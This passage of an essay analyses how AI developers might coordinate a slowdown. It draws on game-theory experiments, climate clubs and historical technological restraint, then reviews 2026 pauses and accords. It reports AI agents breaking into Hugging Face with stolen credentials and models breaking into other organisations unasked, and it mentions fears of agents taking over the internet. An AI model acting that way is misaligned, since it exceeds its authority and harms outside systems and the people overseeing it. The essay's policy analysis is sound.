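When the probability was 90 per cent, the players had a strong reason to cooperate, but half the groups still narrowly failed. When it was 10 per cent, players could earn more on average by failing together than by succeeding. All the players knew the probability, whereas AI developers disagree about the one they face.

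People also need to know how much restraint is enough. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this with groups of ten players, in an experiment described in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025). Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip anyone bought paid €0.05 to each player. If the group bought fewer than a threshold number of chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, the players could discuss a target and make pledges, but the pledges weren't binding.

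| What players knew about the threshold | Groups that avoided the loss | Expected gain to a player from buying one more chip |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 80% | Depends on whether it completes the 150 |
| Between 145 and 155 | 40% | €1.55 |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0% | €0.80 |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0% | €0.55 |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0% | €0.20 |

The last column follows from the rules. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of the €15 loss by one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the €0.05 return. An expensive chip costs €1, so a selfish player won't buy it, although the whole group would gain €2. When the range is only ten chips wide, each chip lowers the chance by ten points, so even a selfish player gains by buying it. Cooperation appeared only once the range was narrow enough for selfish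 players to gain from buying expensive chips.

Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be to escape control, and estimates span a far wider range than those in this experiment. If people behave the same way with AI, a general warning that danger lies somewhere ahead will do little to stop free riding.

Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a later warning could help groups that started out not knowing the exact threshold. They had 240 people play a ten-round game much like Milinski's, in groups of six. Each player had $40, and players whose group missed the threshold lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Some groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of these received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

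If the threshold is set at $120 for comparison, 90 per cent of the groups that knew the threshold would have succeeded, compared with 30 per cent of those that never received a warning. A vague warning, which narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, raised success only to 40 per cent. A more precise warning, which narrowed it to between $108 and $132, raised success to 70 per cent. With only ten groups of each kind, the difference between 30 and 70 per cent could be due to chance, but the precise warning clearly raised contributions.

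Even after the precise warning, most groups gambled. Only two of the ten paid the $132, or $22 per player, that would have made them completely safe. An AI developer with a prize to win would have more reason to approach the danger threshold than these players, who gained nothing by finishing ahead of one another.

In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, a 2020 experiment on the same kind of problem, communication helped cooperative players persevere when their group fell behind, but it had no effect on committed free riders. The researchers concluded that climate negotiators may achieve more by drawing on existing goodwill than by persuading sceptics. A majority of AI developers could follow that advice if it can succeed without the holdout, but not if the outcome depends on the least cautious developer.

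Groups that failed in Milinski's game could learn to do better by playing again, the economist Anna Dreber told the news agency IPS, but AI developers may not get a second attempt.

### Climate clubs and the cost of staying out

If goodwill doesn't persuade free riders to join, the majority can penalize them for staying out. Nordhaus proposed this for climate change after deciding that voluntary agreements had failed. He said countries left the Kyoto Protocol one by one as soon as cutting emissions became costly, because there were "no penalties for dropping out" (IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014)).

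A simplified version of his model shows why large voluntary agreements don't last. Suppose ten identical countries each choose how much to cut emissions. Cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/2, and each unit cut is worth 1 to every country. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit. In an agreement with *m* members, each member cuts *m* units because it counts the benefit to all members. If a country leaves, it goes back to cutting 1 unit, and the remaining members reduce their cuts to *m* − 1 each.

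A member that stays gets *m*²/2 and one that leaves gets (*m* − 1)² + 1/2, not counting what the outsiders contribute, which is the same in both cases.

| Members | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

An agreement among four or more countries does not last, because each member does better by leaving. Nordhaus calls this the small coalition paradox. If all ten countries stayed in, each would get 50, compared with 9.5 if they all acted alone. Any penalty above 31.5 for leaving would keep them in, so no country would incur it.

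In Nordhaus's climate club, members agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a tonne, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. His calculations suggest that a fairly low tariff would attract most countries if the carbon price was $50 a tonne or less. He describes the club as an ideal that will never exist in pure form. His model also assumes that governments care only about their national economic welfare.

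Nordhaus calls the tariff an external penalty because it comes from outside the climate problem. An internal penalty would worsen the problem itself, for example by burning more coal whenever another country did. Developers that respond to a holdout by racing are using an internal penalty, which adds to the danger they fear. Withholding chips, customers or investment would punish the holdout without making anyone's AI less safe.

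The Montreal Protocol had a similar penalty. It restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1991 a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Every country eventually joined. Substitutes for CFCs also made joining cheaper, but AI developers have no harmless substitute for being first.

Amodei has proposed something close to a club for AI. Democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny them to adversaries, and coordinate their safety rules. The advantages of joining and the disadvantages of being excluded would grow steadily until, ideally, the whole world had joined.

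To restrain a holdout, the penalty has to end when the holdout complies. Countries outside Nordhaus's club, for example, pay a tariff until they join. The United States already denies China advanced chips, and Amodei's coalition would require members to reject AI-powered repression as well as accept safety rules. If the Chinese government sees no acceptable way to join, the penalty can slow China's developers but gives the government no reason to make them more careful. A club that offered chips or market access in return for verified safety measures alone would give China a stronger incentive to comply, but it would also strengthen a rival that Amodei wants to contain.

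Clubs work best on countries with much to lose and little hope of winning the AI race, and most countries are in that position. Clubs could stop a developer from moving to a country with weaker rules. But a tariff takes time to do economic damage, and a state that expected superintelligence within two years might accept the damage until then.

### Does technological restraint ever last?

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that societies often hold back valuable technologies for reasons of safety or ethics. She is replying to people who think all these efforts are futile because nobody has ever held back such a technology for long. Her examples include nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering and medical research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people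 a year worldwide.

Grace thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume, because small obstacles can delay even very useful inventions. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. The delay shows that progress isn't automatic, but it is weaker evidence about restraint, because nobody was deliberately holding penicillin back.

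Military technology is a harder test of restraint, since a state that holds back may face a rival that doesn't. States have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, even after an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. These cases show that restraint can last, though fear of the danger may not always have been the reason, because some projects were also expensive, redundant or unlikely to work.

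The surviving records could make restraint look either rarer or more common than it was. People remember the weapons that states built and forget many that they didn't, but a list of abandoned projects may include some that nobody would have pursued anyway.

The 1972 convention that banned biological weapons had no verification system. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia's president acknowledged the programme only in 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force. By the earlier calculation, a response that slow could deter cheating only if the race had less than about a 0.3 per cent chance of ending each month.

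The most encouraging precedent for a short pause comes from biology. In July 1974, a group of leading scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers broadly complied until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with safety rules. They moved from the call for a pause to agreed rules in about seven months, without waiting for a law. But they worked in a small field with few commercial products at stake, and they shared an interest in avoiding stricter regulation.

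Restraint on human gene editing also survived a violation. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had edited the genes of babies, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Other countries didn't rush to copy him. But his experiment gave China no lead that others had to match, and it could not endanger the whole world.

History therefore supports pacing more than it supports a permanent ban with no exceptions. States have often delayed dangerous technologies or kept them to a few users, but they have rarely stopped everyone. The restraints that lasted longest tended to involve technologies that needed years of costly work before they produced anything useful, that one institution could cancel, or that the public disliked. The public is uneasy about AI too, but developers earn money from each new model while they build the next, and no single institution can cancel the work.

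## What happened when some developers slowed down

AI developers have held back several times since 2023, mostly in 2026. When one does, its rivals can match it, carry on as before, or use the time to overtake it. A cautious majority can grow from one willing company if rivals usually match it, but otherwise that company falls behind and does little to reduce the danger.

### A letter and a pledge

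The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, organised the March 2023 letter asking every developer to stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. The letter didn't bind even its signatories, and Elon Musk, who had signed it, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

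No company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 in the six months after the letter, and Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5. But OpenAI had taken almost three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so six months without a stronger model wasn't evidence that developers were holding back.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models then could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, and he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes researchers could learn a great deal from today's models. A developer that ignored the 2023 letter might therefore agree to slow down now.

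At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further. They promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI signed, but DeepSeek did not. Four more companies joined later.

The promise was easy to keep at first, because each company chose its own thresholds and could set them well above what its models could do. In 2025 METR counted 12 companies that had published such a policy. Developers had matched one another in writing policies, but few had yet had to give anything up to follow them.

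### Anthropic's two conditions for a pause

The Seoul pledge made no exception for competitors' behavior, but companies soon added one to their own policies. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Two leading developers had now made their own caution depend on that of less careful rivals, as the weakest-link view would predict.

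In June, Anthropic said it also expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Its reason for not going first, quoted by Felstead, was that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it wanted. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article in the Tech Trenches newsletter, calls this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because a rival would always refuse.

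If every developer adopted only Anthropic's June position, each could honestly promise to stop, but none would ever do so. One developer has to stop first, or someone has to arrange for all of them to stop together. A developer with a long lead is in the best position to stop first, which may explain why Anthropic kept that case in its policy.

Anthropic had such a lead early in 2026 and used some of it by holding back Mythos, its strongest model, from February to June. Amodei wrote on X in October, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. His estimate is the only evidence of how much of the lead it lost, but it fits what would happen if rivals carried on at their usual speed. Holding back a finished model differs from pausing research, because the company can keep using the model internally.

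### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's delays followed an accident. In July, agents it was testing used stolen credentials and an unknown security flaw to break into Hugging Face, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack, which nobody had asked for.

Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and began rolling out a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later. In late September, after more trouble with its agents, it paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when confident it had additional safeguards.

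News broke on 28 September that OpenAI was also halting the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. KTVU reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns about the model's safety. The halt probably cost OpenAI some sales, but it didn't keep the company out of the market for long. By November, Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon* was comparing Google's newest model with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol.

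Anthropic came close to matching the August pause. It wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. But it had its own reason to do so, because a month earlier, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations.

KTVU lists similar incidents at Meta and Google. Meta disclosed one in August. In September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its models had broken into three companies in May. Developers that have the same kind of accident in the same year may slow down together without influencing one another.

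### The answers to Amodei's September call

On 12 September Amodei tried to persuade the other developers to slow down too. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within six to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

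His plan had three steps: admitting embedded evaluators, coordinating standards and pace among developers in democracies, and seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the other developers answered within nine hours.

| Who answered | Time after the essay | Answer |
|---|---|---|
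| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1 hour | "Dario is right" |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2½ hours | Agreed on the need to pace the frontier |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 9 hours | Called the direction correct but said the details needed work |

Altman also promised to match the embedded evaluators, the only specific commitment in the three answers. None of the three said how much they would slow down, or when. Hassabis was also less able to commit Google than his fame suggests. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reports that he had stepped aside as DeepMind's chief executive, although he still chaired it.

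Musk's answer was the most surprising. He had signed the 2023 letter but had not joined the AI industry's more recent calls for a slowdown. Zuckerberg rejected coordination a few days later, and Berkowitz saw no similar change of position in China.

Berkowitz suggests another reason for the sudden agreement. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were pressing their leaders to act on AI, and publicly putting safety first might have been the industry's only way to avoid harsher rules. If so, the executives were responding to political pressure at least as much as to Amodei.

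Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay. The release didn't break any promise, since Amodei had written that pacing would not mean halting training or technical progress, but it illustrates how little endorsing pacing ruled out.

### An accord that all six companies signed

The White House Accord of 29 September attracted more companies than Amodei's plan had. Meta was among the six signatories, two weeks after Zuckerberg turned down a coordinated slowdown. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation.

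These commitments concern how companies supervise their models. A company can keep all of them and still develop as fast as it likes, which is probably why Meta could accept them.

At first the accord had no deadlines. Officials and the companies agreed on some on 3 December, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
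|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, so that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

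Outsiders will now be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor on time. They will find it harder to judge whether the auditor is any good, because the company chooses it. Missing a deadline still carries no stated penalty.

All six companies accepted these terms, one of the three who answered Amodei promised to match his evaluators, and none publicly accepted a limit on its pace. Fewer companies agreed as the commitments became more demanding. A majority could start with terms that everyone will sign and tighten them later, as the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol on ozone did. But the protocol's parties had a treaty and trade restrictions, and the accord's signatories have neither.

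### Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. If that is right, this is the clearest case of a developer slowing its training before anything had gone wrong with the model.

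Anthropic promised to extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Anthropic had also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun training sensitive models on isolated computers. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that such transfers are a sacrifice in addition to the delay. But smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up some of the lost time.

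Scripps News adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, but it kept updating its Mythos and Fable lines. It released version 5.2 of both on 9 November, three weeks before announcing the delay.

The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new one. This may be too pessimistic, because METR staff already work inside the company and could in principle confirm when training starts. The newsletter accepts that there probably was a delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also points out that the same delay was presented as a risk to investors in October and as an act of leadership in November.

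How much does a six-week delay slow a developer down? METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. Suppose that a developer moving at that speed stopped completely for six weeks and worked normally for the other 46 weeks of the year. Its average speed over the year would be

1.9 × 46/52 = 1.68

times the old rate. To get back to the old rate, it would have to stop for nearly 25 weeks. Anthropic didn't stop completely, so on these figures its delay offset less than a third of a year's acceleration.

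Investors didn't seem to mind Anthropic's delay. The company's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay. If companies could slow down a little without upsetting their shareholders, they would lose less by showing restraint than models of racing usually assume.

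OpenAI responded within hours by publishing its own ideas for limiting AI capabilities. UA.News describes no matching delay in its account of that response.

### What developers released in the same months

Google released the most new models that autumn. It showed Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*) and opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Kavukcuoglu announced three more Google models in November, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. The table lists these releases alongside those of the developers that were holding something back.

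| Date in 2026 | Release | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | OpenAI starts rolling out GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI had ended the hold on its largest planned run |
| 22 September | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | Amodei had called for pacing |
| 13 October | Google's Gemini 4 Argon | OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 9 November | Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model |
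| 10 November | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | The same delay continued |
| 12 November | Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | The same delay continued |
| 18 November | Google's Gemini 4 Neon | The same delay continued |

Google released four models in just over five weeks. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports Google's claim that Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index. In late October, Google's best model had scored 50 and Anthropic's 58. Anthropic's best was now at 65, so the gap had shrunk from eight points to at most four.

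The timing doesn't fit the idea that Google was exploiting Anthropic's pause. Anthropic's delay affects a model that it hasn't trained yet, and the company was still releasing its existing models when Google caught up. CNA reports that Google was trying to regain ground after months of delays, and had cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had expected to release in June. Google offered Argon at half price until the end of November, which suggests that it was competing hard for customers, but it would have had reason to do that even without Anthropic's delay.

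A company can release models quickly and still take precautions. Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google said it had tested Argon for misuse and misalignment, and that it had given security experts access two weeks before everyone else. The releases show only that Hassabis's praise for pacing in September didn't keep Google from launching new models that autumn.

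### How much rivals' behaviour reveals

A company's releases are a poor guide to how it responds to a rival's restraint, because companies plan and train models long before releasing them. Google may have decided on much of its autumn programme before Amodei published his essay. Its response to Anthropic's delay would appear first in its plans for later models. It could delay its next training run, keep to its schedule or start the run early, and outsiders can't see which it has done.

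Also, only four delays were costly enough to test whether rivals would follow: Anthropic's with Mythos, OpenAI's in August, OpenAI's in September and Anthropic's in November. No rival clearly matched any of them, unless Anthropic's own pause in August counts. But if there were a 30 per cent chance that a rival would match any given delay, the chance of seeing no match in four independent cases would be 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. So the record is strong evidence that rivals do not almost always follow, but only weak evidence that they never do.

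Most of what outsiders know about these delays comes from the companies themselves. A company has reason to publicise a delay that makes it look responsible and to keep quiet about speeding up. It may also describe an ordinary technical setback as caution. Google's cancellation of Gemini 3.5 Pro held back a product for longer than Anthropic's six-week delay, but nobody praised Google for restraint.

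Developers delayed finished products for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos and Meta did with its agent, but they delayed training only for weeks at a time. A rival would hardly have time to change its plans to exploit a delay of a few weeks. A longer pause would give it more opportunity to pull ahead, so a developer considering a year-long pause can take little reassurance from the lack of obvious exploitation in 2026.

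In each of these delays, one company acted alone, could start again whenever it chose, and had no promise from anyone else. Even rivals willing to slow down if others committed to do the same would carry on under those conditions. Their failure to follow is therefore evidence against relying on example alone, but it can't show whether they would keep a verified agreement.

The next few months could better test whether developers match each other's delays. Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January, or later if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards. If another leading developer postponed a training run in response, with no accident of its own to explain the delay, and evaluators inside both companies confirmed the dates, that would be much better evidence of matching than anything in 2026. If rivals brought their runs forward instead, developers would have good reason not to pause alone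 again.
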